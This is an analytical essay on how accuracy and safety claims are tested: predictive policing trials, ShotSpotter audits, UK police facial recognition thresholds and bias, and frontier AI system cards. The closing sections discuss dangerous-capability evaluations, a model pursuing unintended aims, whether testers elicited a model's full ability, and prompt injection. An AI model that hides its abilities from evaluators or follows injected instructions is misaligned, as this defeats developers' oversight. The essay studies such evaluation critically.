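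In *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) first asked whether an algorithm could forecast crime better than the police analysts who already did so. The algorithm and an analyst each picked 20 squares, 150 metres on a side, for every 12-hour shift. In the accuracy tests, officers did not receive the forecasts being scored, so they could not use them to prevent the predicted crimes.

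| Division | Crimes inside the algorithm's squares | Crimes inside the analyst's squares |
|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, England | 9.8 per cent | 6.8 per cent |
| Sevenoaks, England | 6.8 per cent | 4.0 per cent |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7 per cent | 2.1 per cent |

The algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as current practice did, and chance is an unlikely explanation. This is a better test than most buyers of such software see, because it was run in working police forces on crimes that hadn't happened yet. But it measures sensitivity, the share of crimes that fell in the forecast squares. An officer sitting in a square cares more about positive predictive value, the share of forecast squares that had a crime. In Southwest the algorithm's 46 successes came from roughly 4,700 squares, so about 99 squares in 100 had no crime of the forecast kind.

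The evidence on the second question, whether the forecasts reduced crime, is much weaker. On 510 days in three Los Angeles divisions, a random draw decided whether officers received the algorithm's map or the analyst's. The officers did not know there were two kinds of map. Foothill had 346 crimes on its 62 algorithm days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes a day on algorithm days and 8.9 on analyst days.

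Mohler and colleagues instead relate the number of crimes each day to the minutes that officers spent in the squares. When officers used the algorithm's map, each extra 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that amounts to 4.3 fewer crimes a week per division than the estimated 58.2 if nobody had patrolled the squares. This 7.4 per cent reduction is the trial's best-known figure.

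The trial did not randomise how long officers spent in the squares. Officers went when they had time, and they have more time on days with less crime, so some of the apparent effect could come from that. Crime also fell with patrol time in the analysts' squares, about half as steeply, but chance could explain that fall. Chance could also explain the difference between the two slopes, which is 0.0005 crimes per minute with a standard error of about 0.0007. The algorithm may have prevented more crime than the analysts did, but the trial was too small to show it.

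Five of the seven authors held PredPol stock, and two of them had founded the company. The paper discloses this.

### How the figures reached other cities

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, describes the 7.4 per cent as a reduction "compared with patrols based on crime analyst predictions" and calls the difference statistically significant. In the paper, however, the 7.4 per cent is relative to having no patrols in the squares, and the significant result is the slope for the algorithm's own patrols. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Hot Spot Police Patrolling with Predictive Models vs. Crime Analysts* presents the figure more carefully to governments in Latin America, as a reduction "as a function of patrol time". The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places* classes the trial as "Very Rigorous; Effective". A police chief who consulted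 all three could reasonably think the matter settled.

Many cities adopted predictive policing without waiting for the trial. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, Atlanta tried PredPol in two zones in 2013. Crime fell by 8 and 9 per cent there and rose in the zones without it, so the department expanded the program citywide. Crime in a single zone can easily change that much in a year for other reasons. SF Weekly reported in 2013 that PredPol offered some cities discounts in return for testimonials and referrals to other departments. Departments with disappointing results had little to contribute, so this arrangement would give PredPol good results to advertise whether or not the software worked.

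The research organisation RAND tested a different forecasting model in Shreveport, Louisiana, and found no fall in property crime compared with ordinary hot-spot policing. This finding doesn't refute the PredPol result. RAND's researchers thought the trial might have been too small, or that some districts had not carried out the programme properly.

Kent Police, whose Maidstone division had produced the best accuracy figures in the trial, dropped PredPol in 2018. A senior officer said the software had a good record of predicting where crime would happen, but that it was harder to show that this had reduced crime.

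### Los Angeles counts its patrols

By 2018 residents and civil-liberties groups in Los Angeles were objecting to the police department's data programs, and the civilian Police Commission asked its inspector general to review them. The inspector general's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) repeats the 7.4 per cent figure from the trial, then attempts its own check. Officers spent 41 per cent more time in PredPol squares in 2018 than in 2017, and vehicle crime fell by 3 per cent.

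The inspector general went no further, because the department's two systems for tracking patrols gave conflicting figures. One recorded 3,877 hours in the Devonshire area's squares and the other 901; for Harbor, they recorded 9 and 373. In January 2019 about 74 per cent of visits to PredPol squares lasted less than a minute, so most were probably cars driving past. The square with the most visits, 458 in the month, contained a police facility.

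The review also covered Operation LASER, which gave people points for things such as gang membership and arrests with a handgun, and marked zones for extra patrols. Half of the patrol time in LASER zones came from empty parked cars. Three of the zones included police facilities, and cars parked there may have accounted for up to a third of the total.

The auditors could not determine whether either program reduced crime. Within weeks the department ended LASER. A department spokesman called the data "inconsistent", according to a Tribune News Service story republished by Government Technology. The department kept the other program, PredPol, for another year. In April 2020 the chief dropped it too, citing the cost during the pandemic, though the auditors had recorded that the department was getting the software free.

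### Plainfield, where nobody followed the forecasts

If officers visit a predicted location and no crime follows, the forecast may have been wrong or the visit may have prevented a crime. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) gets round this problem with data from Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people whose police paid for PredPol (later renamed Geolitica) but hardly used it. In ten months of 2018, officers visited only 129 of 23,760 predicted locations, and the department said those visits were coincidental, which made Plainfield an unusually clean test of the forecasts.

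The journalists counted a forecast as correct if police received a report of the right type of crime, in the right place, during the right shift. They drew the squares slightly larger than the company did, which favoured the software.

| What The Markup counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Robbery and assault forecasts followed by a matching report | 32 of 5,722 (0.6 per cent) |
| Reported robberies and assaults that matched a forecast | 20 of 139 (14 per cent) |
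| Reported burglaries that matched a forecast | 8 of 116 (7 per cent) |
| All reported crimes of the forecast types that matched | 34 of 336 (10 per cent) |

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) leads with the first kind of figure and bases its headline on it. The PredPol trial reported the second kind. On that measure, Plainfield's 10 per cent looks as good as Maidstone's 9.8, but the two are not really comparable because 20 squares cover a much larger part of a small city.

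The Markup also concluded that the software did only slightly better than throwing darts at a map. That seems too harsh for robbery and assault. Plainfield covers about six square miles, and by a rough calculation a random square would have matched a report about 0.05 per cent of the time, so the software did roughly ten times better. For burglary it did perhaps twice as well as chance. But chance is a weak baseline, because crime clusters on a few blocks and officers know which ones. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, who had also used the software, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience.

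The count excludes unreported crimes and covers only one small city. It also can't show what would have happened if officers had followed the software's forecasts. Plainfield had already stopped using the program. Captain David Guarino told The Markup that the money, $20,500 for the first year, might have been better spent on mentoring young people. A retired Plainfield sergeant was still praising the forecasts on the company's website, citing a robbery that Guarino had never heard of.

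Geolitica did not answer The Markup's questions and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a larger police-technology company, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to its own patrol product. SoundThinking said it had not bought the forecasting code, so neither the trial nor the Plainfield count is evidence about what those customers use now.

### Chicago's list of people

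Chicago police used a model that made predictions about people rather than places. In March 2013 they sent district commanders a Strategic Subject List of 426 people whom the model rated as likely to become homicide victims. For each person, the model counted how many people previously arrested with them, or with one of their co-arrestees, had later been killed.

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the list for RAND. Over the next year 405 people were killed in Chicago, three of whom were on the list. The people listed were 233 times as likely to be killed as the average resident, but 423 of the 426 survived the year. Commanders had received almost no guidance on what to do with the names, and most told their officers to contact the people listed. Being listed did not make people any less likely to be shot than similar people who were not listed.

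Being on the list made people about 2.9 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though the numbers are small, with nine people arrested from the list and five from the matched group. Chicago police explained that after a shooting, they looked at people on the list as possible suspects. Those arrests may have been correct. But later versions of the model forecast who would be a victim or an offender in a shooting, and police usually identify offenders by arresting them. If detectives start with the list, their arrests will tend to confirm its forecasts. mathbabe's *Chicago’s “Heat List” predicts arrests, doesn’t protect people or deter crime* (2016) recalls an earlier complaint that the department was citing the share of arrestees already on its list as evidence of accuracy.

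When RAND's evaluation of the first version appeared, the department announced that it was already using the fifth. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020), nobody evaluated versions two to five. By July 2018 nearly 400,000 people had a score, because anyone arrested in the previous four years received one. The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019.

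The scores began as a way to find people who might need help, but they also became one possible criterion for tougher prosecution. From 2015 officers wrote them into arrest reports, which other agencies could read. One district commander thought that about 95 per cent of people with a score were gang members or associates, while the department's own data listed 16 per cent as confirmed members. The inspector general called the scores "unreliable" because they were out of date and based on poor data, but did not test how well the later models predicted shootings. The department shut the program down in November 2019, two months before the inspector general's report came out.

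### ShotSpotter's 97 per cent

ShotSpotter, SoundThinking's best-known product, uses microphones on rooftops and lamp posts to listen for gunfire. When they pick up a bang, software estimates where it came from, and the company's staff listen to the recording and alert police if it sounds like a shot. The company advertises 97 per cent accuracy, citing an audit by Edgeworth Analytics, a consultancy it hired.

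The calculation starts from the incidents the system handled and subtracts the errors that police customers reported to the company. An alert therefore counts as correct unless someone reports it as an error. If officers arrive and find no victim, witness or cartridge cases, they can't tell whether the noise was a shot or a firework, so they have no error to report and the alert counts as correct. Missed shots count against the system only if the police learn of them some other way and tell the company.

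In June 2024 New York City's Comptroller, who audits city agencies, published a different count. In June 2023 police responded to 940 ShotSpotter alerts. They confirmed that 122 were shootings and 47 were not, and could not determine whether the other 771 were.

| What counts as a success | Alerts out of 940 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Police confirmed a shooting | 122 | 13 per cent |
| Police did not establish that the alert was false | 893 | 95 per cent |

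If the police had told the company about only 28 of the 47 false alerts, its method would have given exactly 97 per cent, leaving out missed shots. The confirmed share ranged from 8 to 20 per cent across all the months the Comptroller sampled.

SoundThinking replied that a lack of evidence does not mean a lack of gunfire. Shooters drive away, revolvers don't eject their cases, and people often don't call the police about shots. These points are true, and they make 13 per cent a poor estimate of accuracy, just as GAO's 9 per cent was a poor estimate of the Patriot's hits. But they don't support the 97 per cent figure, which treats alerts without evidence as correct. The company also says its consultants found much the same accuracy among customers who reported errors more often. That check is sensible, but it can't detect errors that no customer was able to recognise.

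The Comptroller's count is better evidence on another question, how often an alert gives officers something to work with. Chicago's figures are similar. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) reviewed 17 months of alerts and found that about 9 per cent had led police to evidence of a gun crime. An alert could be worth many wasted trips if it brings an ambulance to a wounded person nobody had called about, but neither count measures how often that happens.

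Chicago's mayor let the contract end in September 2024. New York's police renewed theirs that December, six months after the Comptroller advised the city to evaluate the system properly before renewing.

### When an audit becomes part of the case for a program

The 97 per cent figure is the plainest example here of an audit used to win acceptance. A city council that reads "independently audited" will assume somebody has checked the figure. The auditors checked the company's calculation, using errors its customers had reported. Nobody went out to see what made the noise, and a councillor would have to read the method to learn that. This is close to what Michael Power described in company audits.

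Critical audits can also help a program, though the evidence for this is thinner. Chicago had an outside evaluator, RAND, under contract for years, and the terms of its federal funding called for evaluation. Such a department can point to RAND without having any evaluation of the model it is using, and can answer a bad result by saying that the model has changed. In Los Angeles, the inspector general found the patrol data too poor to support a conclusion, but also praised the department's tracking tools and its "proactive approach". The chief responded with a memo of planned changes. "We will continue to learn and evolve," he wrote, according to Police Magazine (2019). The department kept using PredPol on the promise that it would measure the program better.

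These audits served a purpose. LASER ended within about a month of one, and most of what outsiders know about Chicago's list, including the commander's mistake about gang members, comes from another. But neither Los Angeles nor Chicago had said in advance that a program would stop unless an evaluation showed a benefit, so neither city had to change anything when evidence of a benefit was lacking.

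Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Forecasts about places remain legal. In Britain, Amnesty International reported that same month that at least 33 police forces had used predictive systems, 32 of them to forecast places and 11 to assess people. Amnesty called for a ban, but in August 2025 the British government announced £4 million for an AI map, due by 2030, that will forecast where crime is likely. The map is planned to use data from police, councils and social services, so it should depend less on patrols than Oakland's drug records did. Its makers will still have to decide what counts as a correct forecast. Kent's experience suggests they should also decide, before any force uses the map, how to tell whether it has prevented any crime.

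## A result that holds at one setting: police facial recognition

Facial recognition is easier to score than a crime forecast, because testers can hire volunteers whose identities they know. British police use it in two main ways. In live recognition, software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people and alerts officers to a match. In retrospective recognition, an officer starts with a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop's camera, and searches a database of custody photographs for similar faces.

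The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and in live recognition police choose the threshold for a match. A higher threshold means fewer false matches but more missed ones.

### One system, many accuracies

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the NEC software that the Metropolitan Police (the Met) and South Wales Police use (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*). About 400 volunteers, mostly acting extras and police cadets, walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff on five days in summer 2022. The laboratory later replayed the video and counted how often the software correctly matched volunteers to their own photographs. It also replayed the video against 178,000 custody photographs of other people, where any match to a volunteer was a mistake. Each count covered about 4,000 walks.

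Real watchlists are much shorter, and a shorter list creates fewer chances for a false match. Mansfield therefore divided the false match rate by 17.8 to estimate the rate for a watchlist of 10,000.

| Threshold | Correct matches | Estimated false matches, watchlist of 10,000 | Volunteers falsely matched in the test (Asian / Black / White) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79 per cent | Under 1 in 25,000 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
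| 0.62 | 82 per cent | Under 1 in 25,000 | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| 0.60 | 85 per cent | 1 in 7,000 | 2 / 4 / 0 |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 89 per cent | 1 in 6,000 | 4 / 3 / 0 |
| 0.58 | 88 per cent | 1 in 3,700 | 4 / 11 / 0 |
| 0.56 | 94 per cent | 1 in 1,500 | 8 / 22 / 3 |

The laboratory obtained the study's best-known figures, 89 per cent and 1 in 6,000, after also loosening the settings that decide which faces are clear enough to compare. The other rows use stricter settings, so moving from 0.60 to 0.64 lowers the rate of correct matches by six percentage points, not ten.

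Suppose 30,000 people pass the cameras in a day and ten of them are on the watchlist. At a threshold of 0.56, the software would find about nine of the ten and raise about 20 false alerts. At 0.64, it would find about eight and raise at most one false alert. Police searching for a lost child might reasonably choose the lower threshold, while police who plan to stop and question everyone the software flags should prefer the higher one. If fewer people in the crowd were on the watchlist, a larger share of the alerts would be false at any threshold.

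### The duty to look for bias

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, had brought the case. The judges found that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. They also found that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect people of different races and sexes.

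The judges faulted the force for never trying to find out, either by itself or through independent testers, whether the software was biased. They did not find that it was biased. The manufacturer would not reveal its training data, for commercial reasons that the judges thought understandable, but this did not release the force from its duty. Having an officer check every match did not release it either, because officers make mistakes too.

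A police witness had looked at the people who set off false alerts and seen no sign of bias. The judges pointed out that the force had deleted the data on everyone who passed without an alert, so the witness did not know the make-up of the crowd. An even split of false alerts between men and women would suggest bias if only a fifth of the passers-by were women.

### From "not significant" to "no bias"

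By the usual convention, a difference between groups is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. Mansfield reports signs of a significant imbalance at thresholds of 0.58 and below, with more false matches for Black volunteers. At 0.60 the imbalance was not significant, and Mansfield calls the system equitable at that threshold and above.

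Police described this result more strongly. When the study came out, Jeremy Vaughan, then chief constable of South Wales Police, said it confirmed that his force's use of the technology did not discriminate by gender, age or race. Before the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, the Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, wrote that its algorithm's performance showed no bias. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, said the live system "was, but no longer is, discriminatory", according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

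Pete Fussey, a criminologist who had reviewed the Met's early trials, told the Guardian in 2025 that the sample was too small to support such claims. The Met responds that it relies on independent testing and uses the software at settings where the laboratory found no significant difference. That is true, but it doesn't address Fussey's objection, which is about how large a difference the test could have missed.

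The counts suggest that the test could have missed a large difference. At 0.60, with the looser face detection, the software made 12 false matches involving only seven people. Four were Asian and three were Black, out of 209 Asian and Black volunteers. None of the 170 White volunteers was falsely matched. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 1.4 to 7 per cent for the Asian and Black volunteers and from 0 to about 2 per cent for the White ones. The true rates could both be close to 2 per cent, or the rate for Asian and Black people could be fifty times the rate for White people.

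White volunteers made about 45 per cent of the walks. If false matches fell evenly on everyone, the chance that none of the seven would be White is

$$0.55^7 \approx 0.015$$

or 1.5 per cent, which would normally count as significant. The calculation is a little unfair to the software, since it singles out White volunteers after the result is known. Mansfield doesn't say which test led to the opposite verdict. But if just one of the seven had been White, the same calculation would have given about 10 per cent, so a single volunteer can decide whether the difference counts as significant.

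If the software were twice as likely to mismatch an Asian or Black volunteer as a White one, a study of this size would usually miss the difference. With seven people falsely matched, this calculation could detect the bias only if none of them was White, which would happen about 9 per cent of the time.

The small change in face detection settings had a similar effect. The software falsely matched four Black and two Asian volunteers with the stricter settings, and three Black and four Asian volunteers with the looser ones. The group with the most errors changed even though the people, the video and the threshold stayed the same.

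All seven were between 21 and 30, an age group that made about a quarter of the walks. This is harder to explain by luck, because the chance that all seven would fall into the same age group is roughly 1 in 4,000. Yet the study lists age, along with gender and ethnicity, as a characteristic on which false matches are equitable at 0.60.

The study's definition of equitable is part of the problem. A system qualifies if there is no difference between groups, if the difference is not statistically significant, or if the difference has no practical effect on people. The second condition makes small tests easier to pass, because a laboratory that recruits fewer volunteers is less likely to find a significant difference. The software recognised Black women on the watchlist 83 per cent of the time and everyone else 90 per cent of the time. The system passed because chance would produce a gap that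 large 5.1 per cent of the time, just above the 5 per cent threshold for significance.

The police have a better defence on the third condition. Mansfield estimates, in a separate calculation based on still photographs, that a typical Met watchlist at a setting of 0.60 would produce a false match for about 1 in 4,300 Black men and fewer than 1 in 10,000 White men. The estimated rate is more than twice as high for Black men, but most people in either group will never set off a false alert. Whether the difference matters depends on how many people the police scan and what happens to those they stop. In February 2024 officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, after a false alert, and by his account held him for more than 20 minutes.

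The laboratory's practical advice, to use 0.60 or above where possible, is sound, because a high threshold reduces false matches for everyone.

### From the test to the street

The false alert rates that police publish from deployments are much lower than the rate in the laboratory test. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, the Met used a setting of 0.6 in its 2024–25 deployments and had 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were correct. POST gives the false alert rate as 0.0003 per cent, or about 1 in 330,000 faces. At the laboratory rate of 1 in 6,000, the Met would have had about 550 false alerts instead of ten.

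Seven falsely matched volunteers are too few to estimate the test rate precisely, but chance can't explain a gap that wide. The volunteers probably resembled the people in the custody photographs more than the crowds resembled the people on the watchlist, because the laboratory had deliberately recruited many Asian and Black volunteers and used equal numbers of Asian, Black and White photographs. Cameras may also count the same passer-by more than once, which makes the rate per face look lower. The laboratory's figure seems to have overstated how often the Met's cameras would raise a false alert.

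Deployments provide little evidence of how often the software misses wanted people, because nobody knows when it does. The 89 per cent figure therefore still comes only from the test. That took place on bright summer days and used photographs of the volunteers taken within a day or two of the walks, whereas watchlist photographs may be years old.

The Met's 2025 annual report on live recognition also shows that eight of the ten people who triggered false alerts were Black. The force again said that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Its significance depends on the ethnic mix of the crowd, as the judges said in the Bridges case. Even if half the passers-by had been Black, chance would produce eight or more out of ten only about 5.5 per cent of the time, and about 13.5 per cent of Londoners were Black at the 2021 census. The software may not be the only cause. False matches usually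 pair people of the same ethnicity, so a watchlist with many Black people on it will produce more false alerts for Black passers-by.

Some published figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* reports the Met's claim that a pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon scanned almost half a million faces with "just one false alert". The Met had not released the full evaluation, so outsiders could not check the claim. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, the government's transparency data for the port of Holyhead, gives an incorrect alert rate of 0 for a three-day deployment at a setting of 0.64. The system scanned 2,038 faces and raised no alerts at all. A system with a false alert rate of 1 in 700, far worse than the laboratory's estimate for 0.60, would still have about a 5 per cent chance of raising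 no false alerts on that many faces.

Essex Police paused live facial recognition after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), a blog post by the ICO, the data protection regulator.

### Searching the Police National Database

Forces across the country also search custody photographs in the Police National Database, which uses different software, made by Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of that software with the same volunteers' photographs and about 180,000 custody images. Scores from different programs are not comparable, so a score of 0.8 from Cognitec's software does not mean the same thing as 0.8 from NEC's.

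The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. In the table, a false match is a search for someone not in the database that returned at least one person.

| Threshold | Right person found | False matches, all | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 per cent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 per cent | 0.2 per cent | 0 | 0.2 per cent | 0.6 per cent |
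| 0.80 | 99.0 per cent | 2.7 per cent | 0.04 per cent | 4.0 per cent | 5.5 per cent |
| 0.75 | 99.5 per cent | 13.1 per cent | 2.4 per cent | 18.6 per cent | 23.7 per cent |
| 0.70 | 99.8 per cent | 32.6 per cent | 11.6 per cent | 43.7 per cent | 51.0 per cent |

This time the differences at 0.80 were too large to reasonably doubt. The figure for Black volunteers is an average of two very different rates, 9.9 per cent for women and 0.4 per cent for men. The rate for White women was 0.1 per cent, so Black women were about a hundred times as likely to get a false match, though this ratio is uncertain because the rate for White women seems to rest on a single error.

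At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches, but its rate of correct matches still differed by group. It found the right person in 98 per cent of searches with Asian volunteers' photographs, 91 per cent with White volunteers' and 87 per cent with Black volunteers'. A missed match may benefit a guilty suspect, but it harms the victim. So police cannot make the software treat every group alike just by moving the threshold.

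A false match in a database search mainly harms the person whose custody photograph comes up, who may become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who these people would be if searches followed the pattern of arrests. At a setting of 0.70, Black women would make up 9 per cent of the wrongly suggested top candidates, although they account for about 1 per cent of the arrests in the calculation. The true share may well be lower, because the test database contained equal numbers of each group and the real one does not. The laboratory also notes that whom police choose to search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

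### Who moved the threshold

The Guardian and Liberty Investigates, a newsroom attached to the campaign group Liberty, reported in December 2025 that police leaders had known of the bias since 2024. By their account, the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold to reduce the bias, and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. The council reversed the decision a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The council and the Home Office would not say which threshold was in use.

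The forces' complaint had some merit, since a detective with no suspect may prefer a list with mistakes in it to an empty one, provided somebody checks the names. But the size of the fall is odd, because in the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lowered the rate of correct matches by only about eight percentage points. Either the higher threshold lost many more correct matches on real police images, which are often blurred or badly lit, or most of the lost leads were false. The test can't show which, because the photographers retook any picture that came out badly. The forces could have found out by checking a sample of the lost leads against how the cases ended.

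The Home Office published the laboratory's results that month. Its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* stated that the police trusted their existing training and working methods to keep the bias from harming people. This claim covers officers and software together, but the laboratory had tested only the software. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces used the system. It also said it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias.

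The inspectorate reported in November 2026, and CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, summarises the findings. Police made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 per cent returned at least one possible match. In some cases officers relied too heavily on a possible match without enough further checks. Forces did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect with nothing on file to explain why. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted.

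These findings undermine the Home Office's confidence in the human safeguards, at least for the cases where officers skipped the checks. A search with no threshold always returns somebody, so the 74 per cent figure depends on the settings as well as on how often the person was in the database, and it is not evidence of accuracy. Somebody would have to follow up the investigations to learn how many of the roughly 215,000 searches with a possible match identified the right person.

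The data protection regulator had found similar gaps. Its August 2026 report on audits of five forces made 107 recommendations and told forces to check accuracy and reduce bias, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. On 4 November, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the government promised legal safeguards and an independent watchdog. To tell whether a laboratory result still applies, the watchdog will need to know each force's threshold and when it changes.

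## Passing a safety threshold: frontier model cards

British police choose their own match thresholds, but private companies write the software and an outside laboratory has tested it. A company that builds a frontier AI model does most of this work itself, and also writes the system card that explains its decision to release the model.

### From intended uses to a case for release

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that each trained model come with a model card, a short document stating what the model was for, who should use it and which uses were out of scope. One of their sample cards describes a program that detects smiles in photographs. They list finding smiling photos among its intended uses, but warn that the program is unsuitable for detecting emotions, because the people who labelled the data had judged only how faces looked.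 A shop that read this card would find it hard to justify using the program to identify satisfied customers.

Some developers have kept this part. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from Elon Musk's company xAI, still has a heading for capabilities and intended use. But nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead refers readers to a policy that sets out prohibited uses and extra requirements for high-risk ones. This is practical, but it drops the statement that used to tie the test results to particular uses.

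Today's cards are also much longer, and they make an argument. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Its summary begins with Anthropic's judgements about catastrophic risk and the safeguards it has chosen in response. OpenAI writes in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". Testing alone can't establish that, because somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

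The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards at length, remarks in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that many things have to be in a card "in case something goes wrong". This is similar to Meyer and Rowan's point that following an accepted procedure protects an organisation from claims of negligence. A card can provide this protection and still contain serious tests.

### One test, from task to release

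Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

In November 2026 Anthropic published results for the next version, Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them at length. Participants had 16 hours to work with the model on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths. Graders then scored the reports.

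- No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days. The figure for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days.
- Of 32 participants, 27 stated that they could not have finished in time without the model.
- Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating how new a minor variation was.

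Sixteen hours is two working days, so by the graders' estimate the model saved nearly 90 per cent of the time. But the reports were not very feasible, and a model that can't tell a new idea from an old one is a poor substitute for a rare expert. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

Mowshowitz agrees with the conclusion but asks what higher number would have changed it. The CB-2 threshold is defined in words, without a numerical cut-off, so a feasibility of 5 out of 10 might or might not have been enough. Without a figure set in advance, each model can look like a modest improvement on the last, and Mowshowitz doubts that this method will give warning before a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic could reasonably reply that having experts weigh several kinds of evidence is better than using one cut-off, but outsiders then have to trust the experts. The same problem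 led the engineers Porter describes to adopt fixed rules.

The threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for new chemical and biological weapons among the changes to the company's policy. The new version may well be better, but anyone comparing ratings between cards has to check that the ratings mean the same thing in both.

Anthropic released the model on 9 November in two forms. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) attributes the general release to Fable's biology and cybersecurity safeguards. The decision therefore depended on the claims that the model could not replace rare experts and that the safeguards would stop it from helping people with less ambitious plans.

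OpenAI also has trouble basing a decision on a score. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a simulated laboratory in which the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, run the instruments and recover from mistakes. OpenAI writes that it does not yet have "an indicative threshold for what would constitute concerning uplift". Without a threshold, a model cannot pass or fail the test, though the test may help OpenAI set one later.

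### What happens when a model crosses the line

OpenAI rates dangerous abilities as High or Critical. It kept GPT-5.6 below Critical for cybersecurity because the models could find flaws and parts of attacks but failed, in its tests, to carry out whole attacks on their own. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical ability in a newer model. On 3 September it confirmed the Critical rating and released the model, GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

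OpenAI had said it would at first limit the most advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers, and it strengthened its protections before the release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that by November both GPT-6.2 models, which were on sale, were rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology, and that one was also rated High for AI self-improvement.

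A threshold of this kind determines how much protection a model needs, not whether the company may release it. That is a sensible way to handle an ability that defenders also want. But different tests matter once a model crosses the threshold, because the case for release then depends on how well the safeguards work rather than on what the model failed to do.

Companies sometimes take precautions without proof that a model is dangerous. In 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5's main reasoning model as High capability in biology, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. When a company takes precautions without such proof, a weak test leads to more protection rather than less.

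### The rule-out argument

A rule-out finding is a conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous ability because tests did not show it. To get from that finding to a release, a developer needs roughly four premises:

1. The tests cover the danger.
2. The testers got the model to do its best.
3. The model behaves in use as it did in the tests.
4. The safeguards the developer tested are the ones it deploys.

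Anthropic's *Risk Report* makes a similar argument about the danger that a model might pursue aims its developer did not intend. It numbers its eight claims, including "Threat modeling is sufficient", and lists limitations, so critics can see exactly which step to dispute.

How far a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how likely the tests were to reveal the ability if the model had it. Call that chance d, and let q be the probability, before testing, that the model has the ability. If the tests never raise a false alarm, the probability after a clean result is

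$$\frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d) + (1-q)}$$

Suppose q, the probability before testing that a model has the ability, is 20 per cent, and both companies report the same clean result. That result lowers the probability to 2.4 per cent if the tests would catch the ability nine times in ten, but only to 11 per cent if they would catch it half the time.

### Do the tests cover the danger?

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in something a model reads, such as a web page. In its card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI cautions that its two prompt injection tests came from the same data it had used for training, so they "don't represent a model's ability to generalize to new attacks". A good score on these tests supports a claim about familiar attacks, but attackers have good reason to invent new ones.

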